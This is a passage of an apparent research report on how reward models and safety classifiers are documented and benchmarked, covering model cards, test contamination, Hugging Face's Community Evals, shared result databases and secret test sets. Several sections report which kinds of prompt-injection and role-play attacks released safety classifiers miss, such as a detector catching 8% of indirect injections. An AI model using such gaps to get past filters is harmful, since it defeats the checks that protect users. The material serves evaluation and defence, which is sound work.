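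Leaving a setting out of a model card also affects other people's tests. *Poly-Guard* (2025), another version of the GuardSet-X study, ran each open classifier with the default configuration from its Hugging Face tutorial. The example code on a model's page can thus determine the operating point used in outside tests, even if the developer never meant to recommend that setting.

Reuel and colleagues also scored the documentation of the benchmarks themselves and report a median completeness of 10.7%, or three fields out of 28. This low figure reflects gaps in their software's coverage more than poor documentation. Many of the fields are filled from summaries that a program writes using a benchmark's paper and web pages, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a summary. Among the benchmarks with results for OpenAI's GPT-5, average completeness was 93% for those with a summary and 11% for the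 others. The score also gives no credit for information on contamination control, which the researchers plan to add.

### Who reports the results?

In the same collection, 98.2% of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs have results from only one party, usually an outsider rather than the model's developer. Of the 401 models with a score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, 383 have results only from outsiders and six only from their developers.

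Only 0.8% of the pairs involving safety benchmarks rest on the developer's report alone, compared with 12.5% for general benchmarks and 15.1% for tests of agents. If developers controlled the published evidence on safety, safety benchmarks should have the highest share.

Reuel and colleagues gathered much of their data from leaderboards and outside testing software, which biases the result towards third-party scores in every category. The figure also covers language models that someone has tested for safety, not the classifiers that screen their inputs and outputs, so it doesn't show that an outsider has checked the scores on a classifier's card.

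When different organisations do measure the same thing, their scores often disagree. Reuel and colleagues could compare scores in 181 cases, and in 94 of them (52%) the difference exceeded their 5% threshold. Some of these differences may be matching errors, because their software identified benchmarks correctly only 77.4% of the time in a manual check. In one of their examples, one organisation reports a score of 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro and another reports 61.8%. Llama 3.2 is a family of models of very different sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different models. A card that gave the exact version and settings would show whether they had.

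Formal audits by outsiders are rarer still. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) compared guidelines for ethical AI with actual cards and found an audit reported for only one of the models it examined. Almost all the cards it treats as recommended examples discussed biases and performance limits but lacked a thorough risk assessment.

### Cards for reward models and safety classifiers

No published audit appears to cover the cards of open reward models or safety classifiers. The closest is *Lost in Moderation* (2025), which compares the documentation of five commercial content-moderation services with Mitchell's categories. Two of the five published performance measures. One gave guidance on choosing a threshold, while another warned customers to choose carefully but didn't explain how. Only one identified the version of the underlying model. Customers can't inspect these services' models, so the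 results may not apply to open releases.

Four cards for open models illustrate what such an audit might look for. They are not a sample, so they can't show how common any practice is. Two are for reward models, a Skywork model and *URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B*, which estimates its own uncertainty as well as a score. The other two are for the classifiers from Protect AI and Astroware. The last column gives a relevant fact from a different source.

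| Card | Some of what it discloses | What another source adds |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork 8B reward model, cleaned data | The training dataset, and the removal of 4,957 pairs that overlapped with RewardBench | 445 matching prompts remained in the data (Skywork's technical report) |
| *URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B* | The base model, training on HelpSteer2, and results from using its uncertainty estimates in alignment | The base model's training data contained RewardBench prompts (Lambert) |
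| Protect AI's injection detector | That it doesn't detect jailbreaks, and its accuracy on held-out prompts | It caught 8.0% of indirect injections (Fomin) |
| Astroware's Halo4B | Precision, recall, false-alarm rate and F1 on seven benchmarks | The model it started from has a higher F1 on Aegis in strict mode (Qwen) |

All four cards disclose more than a typical sentiment classifier's card, and the Skywork card is unusually direct about contamination. Its notice about the overlap is at the top of the page, but someone who read only the notice could easily assume that the cleaned data had no overlap left.

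The URM card illustrates a problem that checking cards one at a time would miss. *ES-Trace* (2026), a study of how code-generation models document where their data comes from, points out that earlier audits mostly examined single documents and did not follow the links between them. URM's developers took Skywork's original 8B reward model, from before the data cleaning, and trained it further on HelpSteer2. Anyone who searched only HelpSteer2 for benchmark prompts would overlook the ones Lambert found in Skywork's data. The overlap probably had little effect on Skywork's own scores, but a URM user would have to know about it to judge that.

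The URM card names its base model, so a careful reader can trace the model's history. Only 29.6% of the models counted in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* have a base-model tag. Some of the rest have no base model to declare, but for those that do, a reader who relies on the metadata can't trace the history at all.

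## What checks have hubs and leaderboard operators built, and do they work?

Model cards leave out much of what readers need, so hubs and leaderboard operators have added their own checks. The largest is Community Evals, which Hugging Face launched in February 2026 because model cards, papers and testing platforms often gave different scores for the same model.

### How Community Evals works

According to the launch post, Hugging Face's *Community Evals* (2026), and the hub's documentation, a score reaches a leaderboard in four steps.

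1. The benchmark's maintainer adds a file called eval.yaml to the benchmark's page. It lists the tasks and can specify the prompts and the scoring method. Hugging Face then decides whether to put the benchmark on its approved list.
2. The model's developer records each score in a small text file in the model's repository, the collection of files behind its page. The file goes in a folder called .eval_results and has to state only the benchmark, the task and the score.
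3. An outsider who has tested the model writes the same kind of file and submits it as a pull request, a proposal to change someone else's files. The score appears on the model's page with a "community" badge, without waiting for the developer's approval.
4. The hub collects the scores from all model pages and ranks the models on the benchmark's page.

The date, source, dataset version and setup notes are optional. A safety classifier's threshold has no field of its own, so it would have to go in the notes.

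The "community" badge applies only while the pull request is open. If the developer accepts the request, readers may mistake the score for the developer's own unless the file names its source.

According to Hugging Face's current documentation, a model's author can also remove a disputed outside score by closing its pull request. The documentation doesn't mention any need to give a reason or get a third party's agreement. Suppose five outsiders measure a classifier's accuracy at 77%, 79%, 80%, 81% and 83%, averaging 80%. If the developer closes the two lowest, the average rises to 81.3%, even though every remaining score is honest. The hub keeps a history of changes, but the ranking doesn't show which scores were removed.

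Benchmark maintainers have a similar power. A maintainer who disputes a model's results can use a switch on the leaderboard to hide the model for every task in the benchmark. This moves up the models ranked below it and removes its results for that benchmark from public view on the model's page. The maintainer can restore the model later.

The veto in Community Evals protects developers from rivals who could submit falsely low scores, but it also lets developers delete accurate ones. Hugging Face had faced the problem of false reports before, on an older leaderboard for chatbots. In *Dataset for models confirmed to have training data contaminated with evaluation data*, CoreyMorris asked the company for a shared list of contaminated models. Staff kept the list by hand and refused to automate the process because people might flag a competitor's model.

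### What "verified" means

A score gets a "verified" badge if its file contains a valid token, a piece of code that proves where the test ran. The test must have run on HF Jobs, Hugging Face's computing service, using Inspect AI, an open testing program from the UK's AI Security Institute. These requirements make it hard to invent a score or copy it wrongly. The launch post describes the badge as proof that others can reproduce the result.

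Hugging Face's *Accessing Benchmark Leaderboard Data* defines the same mark as showing "whether the result has been independently verified". But the badge depends on the machine and software used for the test, not on who started it, so a developer could apparently verify its own score. A model contaminated with test data would also earn the badge. Hugging Face acknowledged at launch that the system would not stop developers from training on test sets.

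The "verified" mark on Evaluation Cards, a site run by a group of researchers from many institutions called the EvalEval Coalition, has a different meaning. According to the coalition's *Get a verified checkmark*, a result earns the mark if an organisation submits it through its official Hugging Face account. The mark shows who submitted the result, so a developer's untested claim about its own model can carry it.

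Hugging Face publishes the leaderboards as data, with a "verified" field for every entry, so anyone could count the verified scores, but nobody appears to have published a count.

### No reward models or safety classifiers yet

Community Evals has so far done little for reward models and safety classifiers. In March 2026, OpenEvals' *Official Benchmarks Leaderboard 2026* (2026), from Hugging Face's evaluation team, covered 11 approved benchmarks in mathematics, knowledge, coding, vision, agents and language. It had no category for either type of model.

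Hugging Face may not add benchmarks for reward models or safety classifiers to its approved list soon. In *New Benchmark Dataset*, a thread where maintainers ask for a place on the list, a staff member wrote that Hugging Face was limiting the number of benchmarks for now, to develop the existing ones first. Maintainers there have requested places for benchmarks such as tests of Estonian, Taiwanese law and reading PDF files, but none for reward models or safety classifiers.

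Reward models also fit the system badly because its standard tests mark answers that a language model writes, and an ordinary reward model writes none. When the maintainer of an Estonian benchmark asked about a test that needed custom code, the same staff member replied that support for this was not available yet. A benchmark can use testing software other than Inspect AI if Hugging Face recognises it, but the "verified" badge requires Inspect AI. The leaderboards also show only base models by default, which would hide most reward models and safety classifiers unless the maintainer changes the setting.

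### A shared record that keeps conflicting scores

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a public database with a standard format for test results. Each record can include who ran the test, how they accessed the model, which settings they used and how to read the score. One field shows whether the tester was the model's developer, an independent party or the contributor. Unknown settings stay blank instead of being filled in with assumed defaults.

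The Every Eval Ever database keeps conflicting results. For example, it stores both 63.7 and 48.8 as valid published MMLU scores for Meta's LLaMA 65B, which differ because the testers used different software. Contributors cannot change a record once the maintainers accept it. If the record is wrong, they have to add a formal correction or retraction.

The EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* describes a program that turns records in the Every Eval Ever database into pull requests on Hugging Face, each with a link back to the full record. The program first checks the model's page and flags any score that conflicts with one already there. If a developer closes a pull request, the score disappears from the model's page but stays in the database, which could make up for the developer's power to veto scores on Hugging Face. For now, the program handles only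 four benchmarks, all tests of general language models.

Records can also include the result for every test item, which makes some errors much easier to find. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on fourteen tests from HELM, a public collection from Stanford, and compared each item's result with the official one. On one reasoning test, the official answers from one model, Pythia, were blank and scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers with low scores. A reader who saw only the official average would have concluded that Pythia was bad at reasoning. On another test, the two runs used different examples because a data-processing program had changed the order of the rows.

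The database already holds item-level results for JudgeBench, so it could also take the question-by-question results that are missing from Wang's five-letter experiment.

The database has grown to about 229,000 results for more than 22,000 models, according to the EvalEval Coalition. Its automatic checks test whether a record is formatted correctly, but not whether the score is correct. Most records also lack basic settings, and Evaluation Cards has the same problem because it draws on the same data. Batzner and colleagues found that 98% of results didn't identify the service that ran the model. They also acknowledge that the format only partly supports human preference judgements, which many reward-model tests rely on.

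### A registry that refuses unfair comparisons

Mozilla.ai has built a stricter system for safety classifiers. Its any-guardrail library includes a registry of test scores, which the company documents in *Benchmarks & Model Cards*. The registry puts two scores in the same column only if they share the same dataset version, label mapping (which labels count as harmful), metric, threshold policy and test software. Scores from two versions of ToxicChat, for example, would go in separate columns.

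Suppose two invented classifiers take a test with 100 harmful prompts and 900 safe ones.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset version | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Label mapping | "Toxic" counts as harmful | "Toxic" counts as harmful | Yes |
| Metric | F1 | F1 | Yes |
| Threshold policy | Whichever gives the best F1 on this test | Fixed at 0.5 | No |
| Test software | Version 1.0 | Version 1.0 | Yes |
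| Score | 0.80 | 0.75 | |

An ordinary leaderboard would rank A first, but the registry would refuse the comparison because the threshold policies differ. At its best threshold, A flags 80 harmful prompts and 20 safe ones, so its precision and recall are both 80%. At a threshold of 0.5, it flags 90 harmful prompts and 90 safe ones. Its precision falls to 50% and its F1 to 0.64, below B's 0.75, so anyone who ran both classifiers at 0.5 would find the ranking reversed.

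The label-mapping condition should keep Qwen3Guard's strict and loose scores apart. A missing score appears as a dash and never as zero.

The registry can compare only what contributors write down. The documentation's example record lists the test software as "published:model-card". Two developers could each run their own code, publish the results on their cards and get this same entry, so the registry would treat their software as identical. Instructions elsewhere require contributors to include the card's web address, in which case scores from two different cards would never match. The safest comparisons are therefore between scores that Mozilla.ai measured itself with one version of its software.

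Contamination has a separate field and is not one of the five conditions. The example record, for Deepset's prompt-injection detector, includes a warning that Deepset trained the detector on the dataset used for the test. Its score could still appear in the same column as scores from models that weren't trained on that dataset, so readers have to look for the warning.

No study appears to have tested whether Community Evals, Every Eval Ever or the any-guardrail registry has led developers to report more, or to report more accurately.

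### RewardBench's contamination flag

RewardBench uses a flag to mark contamination. Nathan Lambert, posting as natolambert, announced the flag for "models that we know trained on this dataset" after finding the benchmark's prompts in Skywork's data. Flagged models kept their scores and ranks, with a warning sign beside their names.

The maintainers relied mainly on developers' disclosures to learn what a model was trained on. In *add more contaminated models to the list*, arielgera proposed flagging more models because their Hugging Face pages listed Skywork's original dataset. Without those listings, nobody would have proposed the flag. A maintainer questioned one of the models and a similar one, because their author had said that day that the newly submitted models were not contaminated. arielgera replied that the proposal relied on the information on Hugging Face, and Lambert accepted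 it. The thread doesn't show whether the author or the pages were right.

In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, Wang objects that such a flag gives developers a reason to hide their data. For example, suppose 100 reward models have public training data and 100 have hidden data, and 20 in each group are contaminated. A search of the public data flags 18 of the 20 contaminated models. Of the 82 open-data models without a flag, 2 (2.4%) are contaminated, compared with 20% of the hidden-data models, none of which has a flag. The unflagged models in both groups look equally clean on the leaderboard, and only models with public data carry a warning.

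Wang's first remedy is to label every model as open-source (with public training data), open-weight or closed. In the example, readers could then see which unflagged models had been searched and which had not. Labeling takes little work, since the operator only has to check whether the data is public. But the label could mislead readers about a model like URM, whose own training data is public but whose base model was trained on contaminated data. To prevent this, the operator would have to apply the label to every model in the chain a model was built from.

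A benchmark can also exclude suspect models instead of flagging them. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025), which introduces a reward-model benchmark, leaves out models known to have trained on data similar to its test items. This keeps inflated scores out of the ranking, but like flagging, it relies on developers to disclose their training data, and those who disclose an overlap lose their place in the ranking instead of just receiving a flag.

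Skywork released a cleaned dataset after Lambert's discovery, which is the best evidence that any of these checks changed a developer's behaviour. Lambert published the finding and the flag together, so it is unclear whether Skywork responded to the flag or just to the finding. The flag may also have prompted the author who vouched for the new models to do so.

Skywork withheld the data for its second generation of reward models, which fits Wang's fear. But the new dataset was also hundreds of times larger, and one case isn't enough to show that the flag caused the decision. Ai2 has since frozen the first RewardBench leaderboard, so the flag no longer affects new releases there.

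### Secret test items

For the longer term, Wang proposes benchmarks with secret items and a standard test that uses each reward model to train the same language model. Wang expects this test to be very expensive. Judging by Ai2's PPO results, it would also favour reward models built on the same base as that language model.

Keeping a test secret prevents developers from copying its items or searching for similar training data. When Wang wrote in July 2025, all existing reward-model benchmarks published their data. RewardBench 2 was partly protected at first because most of its prompts were new, but Malik and colleagues released the full dataset with their paper, so this protection weakens as developers train newer models.

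Searching finished models for signs of contamination is unreliable. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) tested ten detection methods and found that detectors can miss contamination.

*NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of Thai legal questions, divides its 1,670 questions into a public set for developers, a secret set for the leaderboard, and a reserve of 672 that replaces the secret set if it leaks. A model that does much better on the public set than on the secret one has probably seen the public questions. Because all the questions come from the same benchmark, this comparison is fairer than Young's, where the new prompts were also of a different kind. For 13 models, scores on the secret set were within 0.07 points of their scores on the whole benchmark.

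The method can miss small effects. If each set had 500 questions and a model's true accuracy was 80% on both, the difference between its two scores would have a standard error of

√(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.025

or 2.5 points. A gap would have to reach about five points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Larger gaps do occur. *NitiBench+* cites an earlier project, GSM1k, which rebuilt a public arithmetic test in private and found several families of models up to 13% weaker on the private version.

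Secret items can leak during the test itself, because an operator who tests a commercial chatbot over the internet has to send every prompt to its developer. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) proposes sending the model and the prompts in encrypted form to a sealed area of a computer that neither side can read. Only the overall scores come out, and the operator then shuts the area down.

Operators can test open reward models and safety classifiers on secret items without exposing those items, because they can download the models and run the test privately. But RewardBench also tests commercial chatbots as baseline judges, and a secret version that did the same would reveal its items to the chatbots' developers.

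Outsiders cannot check the labels in a secret test. This is a serious drawback for safety classifiers, because benchmarks disagree about what counts as harmful. Outsiders also have to trust the operator not to favour anyone, and Truong, Wang and colleagues point out in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that some operators sell access or advice to the companies they rank. The paper proposes keeping the questions and answers secret while publishing what the test measures and the evidence that it does. It gives two examples to follow: the SAT, the American university entrance exam, and the US standards agency's face recognition tests, which use secret images but follow published procedures. For a safety classifier, the public part would have to include the policy behind the labels.

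Keeping the test secret doesn't prevent selective reporting either. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) notes that developers can still try many versions in private and disclose only the good results. To prevent this, the operator would have to limit the number of attempts or publish all of them.

Economic theory gives some reason to expect that secrecy would change how developers work. Truong and colleagues cite a model by Florian Ederer and others in which an employer hides how much each measure of performance counts, so workers spread their effort instead of concentrating on one measure. If a leaderboard hid the weight of each section, developers couldn't be sure how much training for one section would raise their overall score. The result depends on assumptions about how much developers know and how much risk they accept. GSM1k shows that a private test can expose inflated scores, but there is no direct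 evidence that developers of reward models or safety classifiers train less for a test when its items are secret.

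## What evidence should a release carry before it is used for alignment?

A hub can display only evidence that someone has collected, and for a new release that person is usually the developer. Several groups have drafted templates for what developers should publish, but none wrote theirs specifically for reward models or safety classifiers. The groups also disagree on whether test results matter more than the list of models and data used to build a release.

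### The proposals

Chae and colleagues' safety card for open-weight models records the base model and every other model that wrote training examples, supplied preferences or judged answers. It also records what share of the training data came from those models and how much of their feedback people checked. These fields are "strongly recommended", while benchmark scores are optional. Anyone who fine-tunes the model should test it again and update the card, because safety results apply only to the version tested.

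This card doesn't fit reward models well. Its options for model type are base, instruction-tuned, chat and agentic, none of which describes a reward model. Its example of a safety result is the share of harmful requests refused, which doesn't apply because reward models don't refuse requests. The questions about ancestry are much more relevant, since many reward models are trained on comparisons made by a language model.

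Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) review 68 papers on reporting in *EvalCards* and propose a short card that puts test results first. It lists each benchmark with its metric and prompting method, the languages tested, and any risk assessment by outsiders. They also want developers to name a team that answers challenges to the card and to publish deadlines for its replies. When they filled in a card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a general language model, they had no metric to enter for six of the eleven ability tests, and they left the sections for safety tests and outside assessments empty.

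Evaluation Cards is a separate project, despite the similar name. Reuel and colleagues condensed 730 recommendations from 52 papers into five stages: design, preparation, running the test, upkeep and reporting. The preparation stage covers contamination, gaming and held-out data. The project's software fills in the information it can find and shows readers what is missing, but it doesn't give grades or pass marks. It flags conflicting scores using the same 5% threshold for every test, so a few changed answers can trigger a flag on a 50-item test, while a 5,000-item test needs a couple of hundred.

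The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has two relevant drafts. The first, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), sorts the fields of a model card into required, recommended and optional. Its default template recommends evaluation results but does not require them, so a card could meet the requirements without any. The fields for the base model, outside tests and confidence intervals are optional. NIST took comments until September 16, 2026 and plans to submit the final text as a proposal for a voluntary international standard.

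The second draft, AI 800-2, covers how to choose and run automated benchmarks and how to analyse and report the results. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the agency released it on January 30, 2026 and took comments until March 31. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* reports that the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and safeguards against cheating. NIST does not appear to have published a final version by early December 2026. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), a guide from an international network of government AI institutes, refers evaluators to AI 800-2 for tests of AI agents. The NAAIMES guide does not cover how to interpret results, which is what someone choosing a model needs most.

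| | Safety card | EvalCards | Evaluation Cards | NIST documentation draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Optional | Central | Central | Recommended |
| Base model | Strongly recommended | No field | Not among its main topics | Optional |
| Outside tests | Asks whether outsiders took part in adversarial testing | Own section | Shows who reported each score | Optional |
| Error range | No field | No field | Ignored when comparing scores | Optional |
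| Test items in training data | No direct question | No field | A topic, but not yet scored | No field of its own |

All four call for developers to tell readers which tests they ran and how. None has a clear place to report a classifier's threshold. The NIST draft defines a model as only its architecture and parameters, which arguably puts the threshold out of scope.

That draft lets anyone fill the gaps by writing a "profile", an extension of the template for one kind of model. A profile can add fields and make optional ones compulsory, so one for reward models and safety classifiers could require the base model, the threshold and an error range without a new standard.

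### Matching the evidence to the claim

The templates require much the same information whatever the developer claims about the model. A less burdensome rule is to require only the evidence needed to support that claim. The table applies this rule to four common claims.

| Evidence | "Ranks first" | "Suits best-of-N" | "Suits RLHF" | "Safe to deploy as a filter" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report on overlap between training data and test items | Essential | Useful | Useful | Essential |
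| Held-out dataset test | Useful | Useful | Useful | Essential |
| Fixed operating point | Essential for classifiers | Not applicable | Not applicable | Essential |
| Downstream test | Not needed | Essential | Essential | Essential, on the user's own traffic |
| Error range | Essential | Essential | Essential | Essential |
| Outside replication | Essential | Useful | Useful | Essential |

### "Ranks first"

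A claim to first place compares the leader with the runner-up on one version of a test on one date. The release should give both scores, an error range for the gap between them, and the number of model versions the developer scored before choosing this one. Readers need the error range to judge whether the lead could be due to chance, and they need the number of versions because the best of many is more likely to owe some of its score to luck.

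The report on overlap between training data and test items should state whether the search covered prompts, answers or both, how long a match had to be, and how many matches remained after cleaning. It should also cover the base model's training data, or state that nobody has searched it. If some test items match, the developer can rescore both models on the rest. Without such a report, readers can't rule out that a high score comes from memorized test items.

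Anyone can download an open model and run a public test, so outside replication is easy. It rules out typing errors and a setup that favours the developer, but not contamination.

### How big is the lead on RewardBench 2?

Skywork's V2 Llama 8B leads the runner-up on RewardBench 2 by 84.1 to 82.1. The headline score is the plain average of six section scores. If a model gets a share p of a section's n items right, the standard error of that section's score is approximately

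√(p × (1 − p) / n)

| Section | Items | Leader's score | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | 84.6 | 1.7 |
| Precise instruction-following | 160 | 66.2 | 3.7 |
| Math | 183 | 77.6 | 3.1 |
| Safety | 450 | 96.7 | 0.8 |
| Focus | 495 | 98.4 | 0.6 |
| Ties | 102 | 81.2 | 3.9 |

The standard error of the average is the square root of the sum of the squared errors, divided by six:

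√(1.7² + 3.7² + 3.1² + 0.8² + 0.6² + 3.9²) / 6 = 1.1

The three smallest sections hold under a quarter of the items but contribute about nine tenths of the uncertainty, because every section has equal weight. The runner-up's standard error is also about 1.1 points, so if the two models' errors are independent, the standard error of the gap is about 1.5 points. The 95% range for the lead is then 2.0 ± 3.0 points, from one point behind to five points ahead. Two equally good models would differ by at least two points in nearly one in five comparisons.

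The calculation is approximate. It treats each item as an independent right or wrong answer, but Ties, which tests models on prompts with several correct answers, uses a more complicated score.

A reward model run twice on the same test gets almost the same score, so "chance" here refers mainly to which questions the test happens to include. NIST's statistical report AI 800-3 distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on similar questions in general. Skywork's model did better on these 1,865 items. The error range describes how far that lead might change on another set of the same kind, which matters more to users because their prompts will be new.

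The true range is probably narrower, because both models were tested on the same items. An item that both get right, or both get wrong, adds nothing to the gap. Suppose two models score 84% and 82% on 1,000 items. If their errors are unrelated, only the first will be right on about 151 items and only the second on about 131, which gives the gap a standard error of 1.7 points. If they mostly fail on the same items, those counts might be 60 and 40. The gap is still two points, but its standard error falls to 1.0.

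The lead on RewardBench 2 would fall outside the range of chance only if the correlation between the two models' errors were at least slightly above 0.5. Checking this requires comparing their results item by item. The benchmark takes only minutes to run, so a developer who claims first place can usually run it on the rival model too.

### "Suits best-of-N"

RewardBench 2 scores predicted best-of-16 results fairly well, so a good score already makes this claim plausible. The score doesn't show how large the benefit will be, because that depends on the language model that writes the answers.

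A downstream test can measure this without any training. The release should name the language model, the prompts and N, and report three figures: how often an average answer is right, how often the reward model's pick is right, and how often at least one of the N answers is right. The useful result is

share of the possible gain = (pick − average) / (best available − average)

Suppose a language model's average answer is right 50% of the time, the answer the reward model picks from sixteen is right 68% of the time, and at least one of the sixteen is right 80% of the time. The reward model has gained 18 of a possible 30 points, or 60%. If a stronger language model averages 78% and the 80% figure stays the same, a pick that is right 79% of the time looks better but gains only half of the two points available.

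The result applies to the N tested. A larger N gives the reward model more good answers to choose from, but also more bad answers that it might overrate.

### "Suits RLHF"

A release must include a training run, because a benchmark score alone cannot show that a reward model is suitable for alignment. In Ai2's PPO experiment, the three top-scoring reward models were among the worst to train with. The release should name the language model, algorithm and prompts used in the run, and compare the result with that of at least one other reward model under the same settings.

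The developer should measure quality with something other than the reward model, because reward can rise while the answers get worse. The report should also include answer length for the same reason. Results from several points in the run would show whether quality peaked and then fell.

One run for each reward model may not be enough. Ai2's two reward models with identical settings led to results 0.8 points apart. If that difference is typical of noise, a gap between two reward models would have to reach about 1.6 points to be meaningful with one run each, or about 0.9 points with three runs each. This estimate is very rough because it rests on only two results, which is another reason for developers to publish repeated runs.

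Even a good result supports only a narrow claim, such as "improved Tulu 3 8B under PPO". Users need the name of the base model to check whether the reward model comes from the same lineage as the model they want to train, and they need the training data to apply the recipe to their own model.

A developer who can't afford a training run can measure how much the reward model's scores vary across one language model's answers, and how accurate they are on labelled pairs from the training prompts. Both measurements only partly predict the outcome of RLHF, and the developer should say so in the release.

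### "Safe to deploy as a filter"

The developer should choose the threshold or mode on one dataset and freeze it, so that readers know a single setting achieves all the published scores. The developer should then report recall and the false-alarm rate on datasets that contributed nothing to training, so that readers can see how much performance drops on unfamiliar messages. The card should list scores for each type of attack separately, because released detectors have caught nearly all of one type and almost none of another. It should also include the policy that defines "harmful".

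Safety tests are often small, and a perfect score on a small test says little. If a classifier misses a share p of attacks, the chance that it catches all n in a test is (1 − p)^n. The largest miss rate still consistent with a perfect score, at the usual 95% level, satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, or approximately p = 3 / n

A classifier that catches all 50 attacks in a test could still have a miss rate of about 6%. Catching all 300 in a larger test lowers that figure to about 1%. Measuring false alarms takes even larger samples, because small differences matter when most messages are safe. A measured false-alarm rate of 1% has a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.6 points on 1,000 safe prompts and ±0.2 points on 10,000.

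For a classifier, the downstream test is a trial on the user's own traffic, in which the classifier labels messages without blocking them and people review a sample. This gives a good estimate of false alarms but a poor one of how many harmful messages the classifier misses. If 1% of messages are harmful and the classifier misses a fifth of them, 1,000 passed messages will contain about two misses. Users therefore also need a separate set of attacks, including paraphrases, role-play and requests that escalate over several turns, all of which Chae and colleagues list on their card.

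Attackers also adapt to whatever filter they meet, so a model card can't show that a classifier is safe to deploy, only what share of the tested attacks it caught and at what false alarm rate.

### The list applied to two releases

The next table applies the list to Skywork's V2 Llama 8B and to version 2 of Protect AI's prompt-injection detector. The Skywork column starts from Skywork's second technical report, and the Protect AI column starts from the model card.

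| Evidence | Skywork's V2 Llama 8B | Protect AI's detector |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap report | Yes, but outsiders can't repeat the search because the data is unpublished | None |
| Held-out dataset test | Partial: about 70% of RewardBench 2's prompts were new | Yes: 95.25% accuracy on 20,000 prompts from unnamed datasets |
| Fixed operating point | Not applicable | No threshold stated |
| Downstream test | Yes, in the revised report: chatbots trained with Skywork's reward models | None |
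| Error range | Not given with the headline scores; about ±2 points on RewardBench 2 | Not given; about ±0.3 points if only the number of items mattered |
| Outside replication | Ai2's RewardBench 2 scores for Skywork's models agree with Skywork's to within 0.2 points | Fomin found 100% recall on attempts to extract secrets and 8.0% on indirect injections |

Skywork's evidence supports a ranking at or near the top of RewardBench 2 and makes best-of-N sampling a reasonable use. For RLHF, users should check whether the language models in Skywork's training tests resemble their own. If they don't, users can't solve the problem by rebuilding the reward model on their own base model, because Skywork hasn't published the 26 million training pairs.

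The range of ±0.3 points for Protect AI's detector is far too narrow. It applies only if a user's messages resemble the 20,000 test prompts, and Fomin's results show how much recall depends on the kind of attack. When test items come from a few sources, the differences between sources usually matter more than the number of items. The card supports using the detector for direct prompt injections in English, which is close to what Protect AI claims, but not for protecting an assistant that reads email, where the attacks are indirect. Without any further training, Protect AI could improve the card considerably by naming the held-out datasets, stating the threshold and giving recall for each type of attack.

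### Can small teams afford this?

Developers have good reason to worry about the burden of filling in model cards. Chae and colleagues cite legal research by Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, who found that compulsory disclosures often fail to inform consumers while burdening the companies that write them. Chae and colleagues reply that disclosure should work better for model cards because their readers are technically skilled. That is plausible, but they don't estimate how much time or money it would take to fill in their own card, which runs to several pages.

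The other proposals try to limit the burden of reporting. Dhar and colleagues say that a reporting format shouldn't demand tests that require too much computing power. Amironesei and Dunietz advise organisations to fit the work to their size. Reuel and colleagues use software to collect information that already exists, because developers have rarely adopted forms they have to fill in by hand.

Tying the required evidence to a release's claims reduces the work further, because a team that claims less needs less evidence. A student who publishes a reward model with its base model, training data and RewardBench 2 score doesn't need to do a PPO run unless the card calls the model suitable for RLHF. Large companies make the strongest claims and have the most resources to test them.

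The rule could still favour large companies. If only they can pay for training runs, only their models will carry the claim that users care about most. Ai2 or another outside group could reduce this advantage by running one standard training test on selected models from small teams.

### Does disclosure punish openness?

Wang objects that contamination flags give developers a reason to hide their data. The same objection applies to overlap reports, because a model card that lists many matches can look worse than a rival's card that doesn't report overlap.

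Leaderboards can encourage developers to report test items found in their training data by also showing when no such report exists. An entry could read "outsiders searched, 12 matches", "developer searched, data unpublished" or "nobody searched", and the last two should never be presented as better than the first. A developer who finds matches should also be able to keep its rank by publishing a score that excludes the affected items, since that score is stronger evidence than the original.

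Users who sort only by score may overlook such labels, so a leaderboard operator could also add a filter for open data or show models with searchable data by default.

### What if the data can't be published?

Some training data has to stay private because it may contain users' conversations, licensed text, or harmful material that a developer can't lawfully distribute. Amironesei and Dunietz recommend that developers who can't disclose a dataset still describe the characteristics readers need, as far as the owner's objectives allow. That exception could excuse almost any omission, so a description can't replace an overlap search.

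The developer can search the training data for test items privately and publish the script, its settings and the number of matches. An auditor who signs a confidentiality agreement can repeat the search. The developer can also publish hashes, which are short codes computed from every 13-word sequence in the training data. An outsider can then compute the same codes for the test items and look for matches without seeing the data. Hashes don't give complete privacy, because anyone who suspects that a particular sentence is in the data can check. They also miss paraphrases, as any search for exact words does.

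If a release's training data stays secret, outsiders can still test the model. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a government programme that tests models on data their developers have never seen. The programme will start with models that process both images and text, so it doesn't yet help with reward models or text classifiers. An independent group could learn a lot about these from a few hundred new, labelled items.

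### Will the paperwork become a new target?

Once cards influence downloads, developers will have a reason to write cards that look thorough. Chae and colleagues call this "safetywashing", meaning reporting that gives an appearance of safety without improving it. They suggest independent audits, and they also argue that developers will find it harder to be selective if the card, the usage policy and the licence all have to agree. The audits are the more convincing suggestion, because the same company writes all three documents and agreement among them is weak evidence.

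Cards should also ask for counts, settings and dataset names wherever possible. The safety card has a box to tick if a model "resists role-play jailbreaks", and a developer could tick it after trying five prompts. "Caught 182 of 200 role-play attacks in a named dataset at a threshold of 0.5" takes one more line, and an outsider could disprove it if it were false.

Leaderboard operators should also avoid ranking cards by completeness. Developers can raise a completeness score by filling in the easy fields, and in the study of sentiment classifiers, completeness had little relation to performance. Occasionally rerunning a few randomly chosen published results would give developers a better reason to report accurately. So would the challenge process Dhar and colleagues propose, if successful challenges lead to visible corrections.

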